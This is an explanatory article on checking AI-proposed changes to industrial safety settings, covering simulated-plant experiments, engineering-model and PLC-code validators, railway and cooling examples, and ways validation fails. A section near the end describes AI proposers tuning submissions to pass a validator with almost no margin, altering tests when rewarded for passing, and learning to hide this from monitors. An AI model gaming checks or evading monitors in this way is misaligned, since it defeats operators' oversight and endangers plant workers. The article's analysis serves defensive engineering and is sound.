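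The information shown to the approver is just as important. For the 11.0 bar limit, the approver should see the old and new settings as read from the controller, the latest valve test with its date, readings from a second pressure sensor, and the source of the assumed rate of pressure rise. Schweidtmann and Demeyer want each proposed change to state its preconditions, expected outcomes and uncertainty, so that reviewers can see which checks ran and which did not. A person can contribute most where checks did not run.

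*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors to spot in a chain of reasoning, both for human readers and for models acting as verifiers. A human approver and a language-model validator may therefore share this weakness. A fixed form can help, because an empty field for "valve closing time" is easier to notice than a detail missing from free text.

If approvers estimate the peak pressure before they see the validator's figure, agreement between the two is some evidence that both are right. Approvers who see the validator's figure first may only confirm that it looks reasonable. A second approver's signature adds little if both approvers read the same summary.

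Managers can test the review by adding known unsafe proposals to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from loading them. They also have to keep the approvers competent. Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that junior engineers learn much of their craft through the routine checking that AI may take over. A plant that automates this work will need another way to train the people responsible for catching the validator's errors.

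## How have validators performed in experiments and in service?

Few measurements of validators have been published. The most detailed come from a simulated chemical plant where language models proposed operating actions. In other experiments, AI systems changed engineering models or wrote control code. No AI in any of these experiments proposed a change to a certified safety system. The closest example in everyday use is railway software that checks the data of real safety systems, but people prepare those data.

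### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz built OperAItor, a simulated reactor and distillation column that shows what happens to a plant after a validator accepts or rejects an AI's proposals. Ten of its 20 fault scenarios have one fault, such as a failed pump or a pressure sensor that reads low, seven have two faults, and three have three. Without any AI, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. A stop generally means that the safety system shut the plant down, but the count would also include a run that ended in damage or a simulation failure.

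The AI agents could propose only operating actions, not change a trip limit or bypass the safety system, so the safety system could still respond when a bad action got past the validator. A wrong trip limit would weaken the safety system itself, so a low number of stops in OperAItor is weak evidence of how well the validator would judge a change to a trip limit.

The experiment compared five configurations. In the first, the software checked only that a command had a valid form and range. In the second, the language model judged its own proposal in a separate call. The third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes. The fourth used the rule gates from ADMITBench, which check the evidence, hazard, authority and procedure behind an action. The fifth added a 30-minute projection to those gates.

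The digital twin could accept or reject proposals. If none would fully restore the plant, it could also choose the best one it had simulated, provided the result was better than doing nothing. This fallback was important because, in one set of runs, the first proposal met the twin's standard for full recovery in only 3% of decisions.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran every scenario with four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the smaller open models Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. None of them is close to the strongest models of 2026. The models decided once per fault, and again only if a serious new alarm appeared or another pump failed. GPT-5 nano also completed a second set of runs in which it could intervene every five minutes while the fault remained detectable. There were 500 runs in all. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

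| Validator | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule gates | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rule gates and projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every configuration had fewer stops than the plant without an AI. The choice of validator made a clear difference in only two columns.

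When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the digital twin and the rule gates each reduced its stops from nine to five, but the language-model judge raised them to eleven. The judge approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. It had the same training as the model proposing the actions, so it may well have made the same mistakes about the plant.

When GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral decided only once per fault, the validators made little difference. The scenarios probably explain much of this. Seven of them, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum, ended in a stop in most configurations. A model that handled the other thirteen would have seven stops with or without a validator, and seven is the most common number in the table.

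Llama benefited most from the rule gates, apparently because they prompted it to act. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a validator but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with the gates. The gates' feedback on incomplete records may have led the model to a usable command. The experiment didn't separate this effect from the effect of rejecting bad actions.

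Qwen3 did slightly worse with the same gates, having eight stops instead of seven. The extra stop may be chance, but the gates could plausibly have caused it. Many of their rejections were for problems in the record, such as a missing procedure step or a citation of evidence that was not in the ledger. If the proposed action was sound, rejecting it for such a reason left the plant with an untreated fault.

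In the same experiment, the plant without AI lost about $399,000 over the 20 scenarios compared with a plant without faults, and GPT-5 nano with the rule gates recovered up to $265,000 of that. But the experiment assumed that each stop cost $20,000, and 18 stops account for about 90% of the $399,000 loss. The savings therefore mostly reflect the number of stops and add little information beyond that count.

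### The leaking drum

The leaking reflux drum scenario shows how an AI can do harm with a command within its permitted range. The drum collects liquid that condenses at the top of the distillation column. Pumps return some of it to the column as reflux and draw off the rest as product. If the drum is almost empty, the safety system stops the plant.

The leak began at minute 10 of the simulation. Without an AI, the plant stopped at about minute 46. With GPT-5 nano and no validator, it stopped at about minute 23, because the model lowered the target level for the drum. The controller met the new target by drawing off more liquid, so the drum emptied through the product line as well as the leak. A range check could not have prevented this, because the model could choose any level target from 16 to 40 kmol, a measure of the amount of liquid.

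The digital twin avoided the stop by selecting a different proposal, which reduced production and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. This lowered the need for reflux, and the drum then held enough liquid until the leak ended.

In another scenario, the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and moved the reactor's pressure target, both without a validator and with the language-model judge. These actions upset the balance between the reactor and the column until the drum ran low. The plant stopped roughly four hours into each run, after the vent had recovered. Anyone checking only the reactor's pressure would have missed the problem developing elsewhere in the plant.

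Better information did not reliably correct the models' choices. In a smaller test on six failed scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the models an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops and process behavior. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux in several trials while the drum was draining. At most 4 of 12 runs under any one condition avoided a stop.

### What a running plant would change

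The simulation paused its clock while the agents and the validator were working, so no decision could arrive too late. In the runs with repeated decisions, GPT-5 nano averaged 21 seconds per decision without a validator, 29 with the judge, 42 with the rule gates, 143 with the gates and projection, and 167 with the digital twin. The open models ran on a local graphics card and were often slower. Mistral took 405 seconds per decision with the digital twin.

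The reflux pump failure shows why these times matter. Without intervention, the safety system stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after the pump failed. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to 2 minutes to confirm such a failure, which leaves about 5 minutes for a decision. GPT-5 nano would normally have answered in time with any of the validators. Mistral took almost 7 minutes on average with the digital twin, so its answer would often have come after the shutdown. The result in the table assumes that this delay does no harm, though faster hardware would reduce it.

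The digital twin also had the advantage of being an exact copy of the simulated plant, including faults that no sensor reported directly. In the scenario where the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar low, a twin of a real plant that took its starting pressure from that sensor might predict that a dangerous action was safe. The experiment did not test how much such an error would matter.

The rule gates were also closely tied to the test, because the plant profile that supplies their rules includes the 20 benchmark cases and comes from the same plant definitions as the simulator. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped to develop the gates. Misra and colleagues, who published the gates, acknowledge that the current release has no held-out cases, meaning cases that developers do not see until the test. It is therefore unknown how the gates would handle a fault that their developers had not considered.

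Finally, each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once. If a validator had no real effect, each changed outcome would be as likely to be better as worse. A fall from 13 stops to 7 requires at least six changed outcomes, and the chance that all six would be improvements is 1 in 64. A fall from 7 to 5 can result from just two changes, and the chance that both would be improvements is 1 in 4. Llama's improvement with the rule gates is therefore fairly hard to attribute to luck, but most other differences in the table could easily be luck.

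### Eight proposals without an explanation

Plant stops are an indirect measure, because they also depend on how good the proposals are. A more direct test is to submit proposals known to be unacceptable. Vyas and Mercangöz did this with a program that submitted one predefined proposal for each of the 20 scenarios, and the rule gates blocked 12. Four of the blocked proposals were attempts to bypass a safety function, six were requests for blowdown or emergency cooling without the necessary evidence, and two omitted steps from the procedure.

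They do not explain what happened to the other eight. If all eight were unacceptable and the gates let them through, the gates missed 40% of the bad proposals. But some may have become acceptable in a particular scenario. For example, a request to open the blowdown valve would be unjustified at normal pressure but could be reasonable at high pressure. Because either explanation is possible, the 40% figure cannot serve as a miss rate. The project has published its software and records, which may allow other researchers to resolve the question.

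The result for safety functions is clearer but narrow. The gates blocked all four explicit bypass attempts, which their rules forbid by name. The test included no proposals to raise a trip limit too far, which can disable a safety function just as effectively without the request mentioning a bypass.

### Zero dangerous changes in 29 cases

Wang and colleagues tested a prototype that checks the changes AI agents make to engineering models, mainly of a battery cooling plate and a metal bracket, before the new version becomes the official one. They wrote 29 hazardous cases, such as a calculation based on an outdated model or a plan that leaves out a required check, and counted how many changes became official under four increasingly strict configurations.

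| Configuration | Hazardous changes accepted |
|---|---|
| Trust the tool's report of success | 29 of 29 |
| Add version checks | 26 of 29 |
| Add isolation of the new version and a final check for changes | 22 of 29 |
| Add the engineering rules | 0 of 29 |

General software safeguards stopped only seven of the 29 cases, and stopping the other 22 required rules about the engineering content. The full configuration rejected 22 cases, held four because it lacked a required fact, and sent three back because the official version had changed in the meantime. It also accepted all six harmless changes in a companion test.

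Wang and colleagues insist that 0 failures in 29 cases is not a safety probability. The result shows that the validator follows its specification on a fixed list of known faults, but doesn't measure how it performs on other faults. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample of all hazardous changes, zero failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the validator misses fewer than about 10% of them.

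Another part of their work shows how easily such scores improve when developers can adjust to the test. Some of the cases were written by a contributor who had not programmed the rules but had guidance that included their names. On a set of 40 cases, the validator at first gave exactly the expected decision in 28. After the team revised the rules, the cases and the expected answers, it did so in all 40. Some of the original mismatches came from errors in the expected answers, so the lower score wasn't a fair measure of the validator either.

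The experimenters also tested the prototype with missing facts. When each of four required facts was missing 20% of the time, the validator held up 55.5% of the sound changes, then accepted them once the facts were available again. When the experimenters instead made it treat missing facts as satisfactory, it allowed 48 of 200 hazardous changes.

A less scripted test used a language model in 72 sessions with simulated tools. The full rules blocked all 64 of its unsafe attempts. The model eventually completed 54 tasks, and the other 18 went to a person after six unsuccessful turns. With only the general software safeguards, it completed 52 tasks, made 16 unsafe changes official and left four to a person. The engineering rules therefore prevented unsafe changes but left more work for people. However, the same rules defined which attempts counted as unsafe, so any unsafe attempt they did not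 recognise would not appear in these figures.

### A correct rule that received the wrong fact

In trials with real design software, the agents made 49 changes official, and the programs that ran the trials reported no dangerous ones. A later review of the files found that, for all 18 changes to the bracket, the design software had recorded that the bracket's mounting interface was not preserved. An audit script written to check the changes independently still passed 17 of those 18.

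The validator had a rule that would have rejected these brackets, but it never received the software's warning because the program connecting the two always reported that the mounting interface matched. In a separate mistake, the audit script treated the distance a hole had moved as its distance from the edge of the plate.

In one of the designs, a hole with a radius of 3.2 mm was centred at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long, so its far side would be about 3.7 mm beyond the edge. The requirements called for at least 4 mm of metal between the hole and the edge. Wang and colleagues corrected the connecting program and reran the same 18 records. This time the rules rejected all of them and accepted an unmodified bracket. The rule worked once it had the right fact, but the test covered only faults that the team already knew about.

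A similar mistake could occur in a plant. Suppose the validator has a rule that rejects a trip limit when the valve closes too slowly, but the program that reads the valve test record always supplies "4 seconds". The rule would pass all its own tests, but the validator would approve every proposal that was unsafe only because the valve was slow. To find this fault, engineers have to test the whole path by putting a slow closing time into the original record and checking that the validator rejects the change.

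Repairs to rejected proposals need the same care. In a further test with 15 brackets, the experimenters edited the facts they gave the validator and resubmitted the cases, and it allowed all 15. For three of them, the new facts listed the holes in their normal positions, but the design files still had a hole only 2.8 mm from the edge. A validator should therefore clear a confirmed violation only after it has read a new result from the equipment or design.

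### AI-written controller code

Control code allows a stricter test, because compilers and model checkers can examine it automatically. LLM4PLC returns the errors these tools find to a language model, which corrects its code with a user's guidance. Agents4PLC divides the work among several AI agents and checks the programs with CERN's PLCverif. It also provides 117 programming tasks for comparing systems.

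*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor that accepts a program only if the logs record that the current version passed every required check. Any edit cancels all earlier results. If the AI claims to have passed a test but the log has no record of it, the test counts as not done. The system also compares a checksum of the delivered file with that of the file it last compiled. After a failed check, the AI can attempt a repair twice before the system reports the task as incomplete.

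A separate model checker that the AI could not see checked the finished programs for the 117 tasks. Averaged over seven language models, 72.6% passed, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier system. This is progress, but the pass mark is too low for a safety function. A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties for its task, so with ten properties it could fail two and still pass, even if one of them required the feed valve to close at high pressure.

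Engineers who reviewed the 117 tasks in this established test collection also found faults in 43 of the specifications used as answer keys, including wrong constants and contradictions. A validator that relied on one of these specifications could approve code with a wrong limit.

A second test was closer to industrial work. In 65 tasks, the AI had to add control logic to an existing project, and the experimenters compared the running program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program. Tu and colleagues report an average score of 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the best alternative. With one of the language models, adding the checks layer by layer raised the score from 23.1 to 54.1. Much of the improvement came from programs that had previously failed to compile or produced no output. Wrong output values remained a problem in programs that ran.

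Some of these errors can survive because the AI writes its own tests before the independent judge sees the program. Suppose a requirement to trip at 10 bar means 10 bar above atmospheric pressure, but the AI takes it to mean absolute pressure. The program will then trip about 1 bar too early. A test the AI bases on the same misreading will check for the same wrong value, so the program will pass.

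KUKA, a maker of industrial robots, uses the system in its engineering software, and several internal projects reported that development time fell by an average of 45%. Some of the developers work for KUKA, and the figure measures speed, not safety. Physical trials are rarer. When the agents of Liu and colleagues programmed a real sorting workstation, they included a safe response to one foreseeable problem by making the conveyor stop and wait for an operator if all the storage places are full. A person was still on site to confirm what the equipment did.

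### Railway signalling data

Railways have used software to check safety-related configurations for many years. A signalling supplier often writes one general control program and adapts it to each line with data on the positions of signals, points, track sections and gradients. Engineers may develop the program with the B method, in which they prove mathematically at each step that the code still meets its specification. The proof relies on assumptions about the data, for instance that each track section begins where the previous one ends, so an error in the data can make a proven program unsafe.

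ProB, a tool for checking statements written in the language of the B method, can test whether a line's data meet these assumptions. If they don't, it identifies the track section or signal that breaks the rule. Siemens applied it to the data for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, and it found in minutes the same errors that engineers had taken about a month to find by hand. Siemens later used the tool on other lines, including Line 1 of the Paris Metro.

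The speed matters most when a railway moves a signal or adds a set of points, because engineers can run all the rules again instead of trying to predict which ones the change could affect. A process plant could do the same after any change to its safety configuration.

This is the closest example to a validator for a safety system, because a mistake in the data could cause a collision. But the proposers are engineers, and the supplier still needs approval for the finished system. The comparison with hand checking also covers only errors that somebody had already found. If a surveyor records a signal 50 metres from its true position, the data can still satisfy every rule.

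### Data-centre cooling

In Google's data centres, the proposer is an AI. At first it recommended cooling settings, and operators chose whether to apply them. In 2018, Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites while operators supervised. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and selected the best ones within a set of safety limits.

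The AI ran on remote computers and sent its commands to each site's own control system. Local software checked the commands again, against limits set by the operators, before applying them. If the AI lost its connection or its commands broke a limit, the ordinary control system could take over, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. The AI thus acted as a proposer and the local software as a validator, with a conventional controller ready to continue if the validator refused a command.

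Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. This shows that the AI could do useful work inside the limits, but not how many unsafe commands the local check would catch. The task was also easier to check than a change to a trip limit, because operators can see a rising temperature and reverse the command, and the AI was not allowed to change the limits on its own commands.

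## Where does validation stop working?

If the operators of Google's data centres chose a bad limit for the cooling, the local software would let harmful commands through while working as designed. A validator for safety settings likewise depends on people's choices, as well as on a model of the plant, the software that loads approved changes, and how many times an AI may try again after a rejection.

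### A hazard missing from the specification

Suppose the vessel's feed valve takes 4 seconds to close because somebody slowed it down years ago with an adjustable setting. An AI proposes removing the slowdown so that the valve closes in 1 second. With the trip limit at 10.0 bar and the 1-second filter, this lowers the peak pressure from 10.825 to 10.375 bar. The vessel becomes safer by the only measure in its safety requirements specification, so the validator accepts the change.

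The feed, however, is a liquid that flows at 2 metres per second through a pipe 600 metres long. Stopping it abruptly sends a pressure wave back up the pipe, an effect known as water hammer:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed

With a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, the pressure rises by 24 bar. The pipe gets this full surge if the valve closes before the wave travels to the far end and back, which takes 1 second. Closing the valve steadily over 4 seconds reduces the surge to about 6 bar. Somebody slowed the valve to protect the pipe but never recorded the reason.

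Running more checks against the same specification would not reveal errors or gaps in it. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge this limit in their own rule gates, which can show that an action complies with the written policy but not that the policy is correct. An AI can also introduce a gap, as in Wang and colleagues' example of an agent that leaves the pressure-drop requirement out of its plan for a new cooling plate.

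The best available remedy is to record why each setting has its value, and to have the validator escalate any change to a setting with no recorded reason. A person would then have to find out why the valve is slow. This works only for hazards that somebody once thought of. For other hazards, plants still rely on hazard studies, preferably with people who know the equipment on both sides of the valve.

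### Beyond the range of the model

Raising a trip limit lets the plant enter a range for which there is no data. The vessel's records of past upsets stop at about 10.8 bar, because the trip has always acted at 10.0. If the pressure comes from a reaction that speeds up as it heats, it might rise at 0.15 bar per second up to 10.8 bar and at 0.25 bar per second above 11 bar. A limit of 11.0 bar with the 1-second filter would then give a peak of 12.375 bar instead of the calculated 11.825. A digital twin fitted to the records could reproduce every past upset and still fail to predict the faster rise.

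Raising the limit in small steps wouldn't supply the missing data, which only a real upset would produce. The validator can store the range of conditions on which each number in its model is based, and escalate any proposal that goes outside that range. Engineers can then test the reaction in a laboratory or assume a faster rise.

A model's projection can also end before a problem appears. The projections in OperAItor cover 30 minutes, but the reactor's pressure control takes 33 minutes to settle after an ordinary change of target. When Vyas and Mercangöz ran the plant without an AI and left the faults in place, the plant stopped more than 30 minutes after the first fault in nine of the 20 scenarios. With the failing hydrogen vent, it stopped after 168 minutes. The projections also assume that the present faults continue and that no new ones occur.

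Repeating the projection as time passes helps. The digital twin kept the plant running in the vent scenario, where GPT-5 nano without a validator caused a stop. But repetition only helps if a remedy still exists once the danger is within 30 minutes. A longer projection takes more computing time. When GPT-5 nano made one decision per fault, simulation took 117 of the 147 minutes of decision time with the twin. On that basis, projecting four hours ahead would raise the average decision time from about 2 minutes to about 13.

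Some consequences of a configuration change take years to appear. A lower trip limit reduces the peak pressure, but it may also make the plant trip every month instead of every year. Each shutdown and restart heats and cools the metal, and repeated cycles can crack it. A simulation of a single upset would not show these cracks. A plant can deal with such effects by giving each approval a review date and counting the trips since the change.

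### Between two safe settings

Engineers may want to re-range the vessel's pressure sensor from 0–20 bar to 0–40 bar and change the scale in the controller to match. Both the old and the new pair of settings are safe. If they change the sensor first, the trip would act at 20 bar instead of 10 until they change the controller's scale. If they change the controller first, it reads double the true pressure, so the trip acts at a true pressure of 5 bar. This stops the plant at once because the vessel normally runs at 8 bar.

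With three sensors, engineers can avoid both problems by putting one sensor on bypass, changing and testing it, and returning it to service before they start on the next. The validator has to check each intermediate configuration as well as the final one. If there is only one sensor, the change should wait for a planned shutdown.

The work may also stop halfway, such as when a connection fails or an approval expires. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses this problem for industrial robots, where interrupting a movement can itself create a risk. The article recommends approved exit states, which define what the machine should do if it loses permission partway through. Engineers can test these by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the plan. For the half-changed sensor, the exit state would be to stay on bypass, because returning it to service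 would give the controller a false reading.

### Margin lost in small steps

In the next example, the vessel undergoes four changes over several years. For each one, the validator calculates the peak pressure with the complete new configuration, and every result is below 12.0 bar.

| Change | Peak pressure | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.825 bar | 1.175 bar |
| Trip limit raised from 10.0 to 10.3 bar | 11.125 bar | 0.875 bar |
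| Filter lag raised from 1 to 2.5 seconds | 11.35 bar | 0.65 bar |
| New feed valve that closes in 5.5 seconds instead of 4 | 11.575 bar | 0.425 bar |
| Higher production, so pressure can rise at 0.18 bar per second | 11.83 bar | 0.17 bar |

No single change uses more than 0.3 bar, about a quarter of the original margin. After all of them, a sensor that reads 0.2 bar too low is enough to let the pressure exceed 12.0 bar, whereas the vessel could originally have tolerated an error almost six times as large. The margin was meant to cover errors that the formula leaves out, but the validator approved changes that used it.

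Rules that limit only the size of each change are weaker still. If a rule allows any change that raises a function's probability of failure on demand by no more than 5%, fifteen such changes can double it. An increase from 0.005 to about 0.0104, for example, would drop the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

The remedy is to measure the total margin lost since the last full hazard assessment and to set aside part of the margin as a reserve that software may not use. With a reserve of 0.5 bar, the validator would have referred the decision on the new valve to a person.

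### The speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed restrictions that the signallers' screen showed as in force. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the restriction was 30 km/h to give people crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the official report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the settings on the screen came to differ from those in use. The incident involved neither AI nor a change by an engineer.

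The line has no trackside signals. A computer in the control centre tells each train by radio how far it may go and how fast. Signallers enter temporary restrictions at a terminal, and a server passes them to the radio computer. At that time, the radio computer kept them in memory that was erased when it restarted. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, and the server was supposed to resend the restrictions each time.

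When the radio computer restarted at about 23:10 the evening before, the server sent it no restrictions. The software thread that sent them (a part that runs alongside the others) had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The same thread reported to the screen which restrictions the radio computer held, so the screen kept showing the data from before the restart, with green flags for all seven restrictions. The signallers compared the screen with a printed list, as their instructions required, found no difference and let the trains run. An automatic comparison on the server should have kept the release button disabled, but the thread's failure prevented that too.

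The safety case depended on this visual check. The server had been designed to SIL 2, but the speed data required SIL 4, and the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could do this only if the screen received its data by a separate path from the upload. According to RAIB, neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified a separate path, so the developers probably did not know they needed one. The hazard analysis required the screen to agree with the radio computer, but the corresponding test did not cover a failed thread.

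For a high-speed line in France, Ansaldo had switched to memory that keeps the restrictions through a restart. It did not consider the same change necessary in Wales because the signallers were already checking the screen.

Only a probable cause of the failure is known, because staff deleted the database while restoring the service and the system overwrote its logs. After the failure, the control centre at first re-entered all restrictions by hand after each restart and sent out a test train. Later it used a separate data logger to check the restrictions. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, reports that since May 2022 the radio computer has stored them in memory that survives a restart. The case for the new software rested mainly on compliance with development standards. Testing was only a minor part of it, since tests cannot guarantee that software works.

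Reading back a trip limit in a process plant has the same weakness if the program that loads the limit also supplies the reading. A separate program should read the controller, and each reading should include a fresh random number, as in the ITER design, so that nobody can mistake an old answer for a new one. The plant should repeat the comparison after every restart, even if nobody has changed anything. Engineers should also stop the loading program deliberately to check whether the display reports a fault. Simon French, chief inspector at RAIB, made the broader point that digital railways must detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

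### Volume and repeated attempts

A validator with a low miss rate will still approve unsafe changes if it receives enough of them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals a year, 2% of them are unsafe, and the validator misses 1% of the unsafe ones:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2 unsafe approvals a year

If the AI proposes 20 unsafe changes a year and the validator has a 1% chance of accepting each one, the validator will approve an unsafe change once every five years on average. Now suppose the AI may make up to four attempts at each change, as in OperAItor, and every attempt at an unsafe change has an independent 1% chance of acceptance. The chance that the validator accepts at least one of four attempts is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. For the same 20 proposals, that gives about 0.8 unsafe approvals a year, or one every fifteen months. If each unsafe setting stays hidden for five years, the plant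 will have about four of them on average at any time.

The attempts are rarely independent in practice. A validator with fixed rules and data gives the same answer to the same proposal, so resubmitting it adds no risk and the figure stays at 0.2. If the AI revises the proposal each time, it may eventually reach a case that the rules handle badly, and the figure could be well above 0.8.

Repeated errors also affect how a plant should measure the miss rate. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a judge wrongly passed four runs, all attempts at the same task. Counting runs would put the upper bound on its false-acceptance rate at about 20%, but counting tasks puts it at about 37%. Showing a rate of 5% or less takes about 59 separate unsafe tasks with no false acceptances. By the same arithmetic, showing 1% or less takes 299, or fifteen years of unsafe proposals in this example.

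A plant can limit the number of attempts for each purpose, so that an AI can't get four more attempts by describing the same change as a new request. It can also limit the total, but with four independent attempts per proposal, it would have to allow only about 250 proposals a year to bring the figure back to 0.2. This limit is likely to be unpopular, since Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect much of the benefit of AI agents to come from their speed.

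### Learning to satisfy the check

When the validator rejects the double change to the vessel, it might report a peak of 12.425 bar against a limit of 12.0. The AI can then lower its proposed trip limit from 11.0 to 10.57 bar and keep the 5-second filter. The new peak is 11.995 bar, so the change passes, but with almost no margin for a slower valve or a sensor error. The AI has corrected what the validator measured, but it still hasn't established why the trip fires.

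Feedback can have a similar effect on the records an AI submits with its commands. In the later runs by Vyas and Mercangöz, an AI could correct its record and resubmit the same commands. That is reasonable if the record omitted a measurement that supports the action. But an AI could also learn which citation the rules require and add it to any action of that type.

An AI that searches for a proposal that will pass validation tends to find the validator's errors. Suppose a simulation wrongly passes one in six slightly unsafe combinations of settings, and its errors are independent across combinations. An AI that tries ten of these combinations has an 84% chance of finding at least one that passes, even if it has no intention to deceive.

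The effect can become lasting if the supplier trains the AI using records of which proposals passed. In recent experiments, models rewarded for passing automatic tests sometimes tailored their programs to those tests, or altered the tests, without solving the task. In some cases, training models against a monitor taught them to hide this behaviour. The experiments mainly involved software tasks, so it is unknown how often this would happen with plant settings.

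One remedy is to vary how much the feedback reveals. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a system that tells the AI exactly what a rejected plan lacks and gives it a limited chance to submit a replacement, which must pass the same check. This works well when a document is missing. For a physical limit, the validator could name the failed check without giving the distance to the limit, although the AI would then waste more attempts. The plant can also leave some checks out of the feedback. If proposals increasingly pass the disclosed checks but fail the hidden ones, the AI is probably learning what the disclosed checks accept. Training should not reward the AI for getting proposals accepted by the validator.

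### The cost of rejection and delay

A validator that rejected every change would never approve an unsafe one, but it would also leave every existing mistake in the configuration. Suppose one of those mistakes is a trip limit of 40.0 bar, which leaves a vessel unprotected against an upset that occurs once in eleven years on average. The chance that the upset occurs while the limit is uncorrected is about 1 in 4,000 each day, or about 9% over a year.

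Wrongly approving a change from 10.0 to 40.0 bar creates the same daily risk. By contrast, wrongly rejecting a change that would only prevent false trips reduces production and perhaps adds some wear. The validator therefore should not treat every rejection as cautious.

A validator that must judge arbitrary programs will inevitably reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the statement in its title, but it also shows that a validator can still be useful if people first decide which safe programs it must allow, and if there is a checkable list that includes all of those programs and no forbidden ones. The list can leave out other safe programs, but such a list does not exist for every choice of required programs. The theorem doesn't apply to a trip limit chosen from a short range, because a computer can check every value, but a validator for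 freely written control logic may run into the problem in practice.

For the vessel, the must-allow list could include returning a trip limit to its specified value and ending a bypass that has exceeded its permitted time. These requests would still need checks and authorisation, but they should take priority over requests that only reduce false trips.

A correct decision can also come too late, as it could after the reflux pump failure. Faster checks may be good enough for urgent operating actions. With GPT-5 nano deciding once per fault, the rule gates averaged 28 seconds per decision and the digital twin averaged 118 seconds. Engineers can also check common responses in advance, such as starting a standby pump. The validator then only has to confirm that the pump is available and the fault is the expected one.

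Each type of request needs a deadline and a defined result if the validator misses it. If the request is for an operating action, the plant can carry on without it and rely on the safety system. That does not work if the request is to repair the safety system itself, so that request should go to a person.

### Who validates the validator?

The validator's rules are settings too, and they can contain the same kinds of mistake. If somebody enters the vessel's highest safe pressure as 21.0 bar instead of 12.0, the validator will approve almost any trip limit in the permitted range. Schweidtmann and Demeyer also warn that an error in one shared check could spread to many designs at once.

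Rules can also become outdated without anyone editing them, for example when a routine software update changes what they mean. Version 1.1 of OperAItor changes the range of a steam valve and the limits on some operating targets, so Vyas and Mercangöz warn that their results from version 1.0 may not match those from the new version. Wang and colleagues require a system to re-evaluate earlier acceptances when the models, tools or other dependencies behind them change.

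Outdated evidence also played a part on the Cambrian line. The independent assessor asked for proof of a full assessment of the French server on which the Welsh one was based. The assessor received a review by the French railway company and closed its query. The French project then changed how the system stored speed restrictions, so the finished French system was safer than the one in Wales. RAIB advises assessors to find out what an earlier review covered, and at what stage of the project, before relying on its conclusions.

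Plants should put changes to the validator through management of change, with reviewers who do not maintain the proposer. A useful test is to run the old and new versions on every past proposal and explain each decision that differs. Plants should also check the current configuration against the new rules, because a setting approved under the old rules may now fail. The tests should include unsafe changes that the rule writers have not seen. If several plants share the rules, one can try an update while the others keep the old version, although serious errors may not appear during the trial.

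Another program could check the validator, but someone would then have to check that program. The checking has to end with something people can examine directly. An engineer can check the peak-pressure formula by hand because it has only five inputs, but it covers nothing outside the vessel. The plant model in OperAItor has 113 variables and can show that a change at the reactor will drain a drum elsewhere, but nobody could confirm that the model is correct by reading it once. Its developers run 178 automated tests on the software and still list effects that it leaves out, such as liquid flooding the trays of the distillation column.

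A plant can use both the simulation and the formula if each can reject a change and neither can overrule the other. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that adding a second check that must also pass cannot increase false acceptances on a fixed set of proposals, but can increase false rejections. If passing either check were enough, the reverse would hold. The proof doesn't cover what an AI does after a rejection. If the simulation wrongly rejects a sound change and the AI replaces it with an unsafe one, the formula has to catch a proposal the AI would not otherwise have made.
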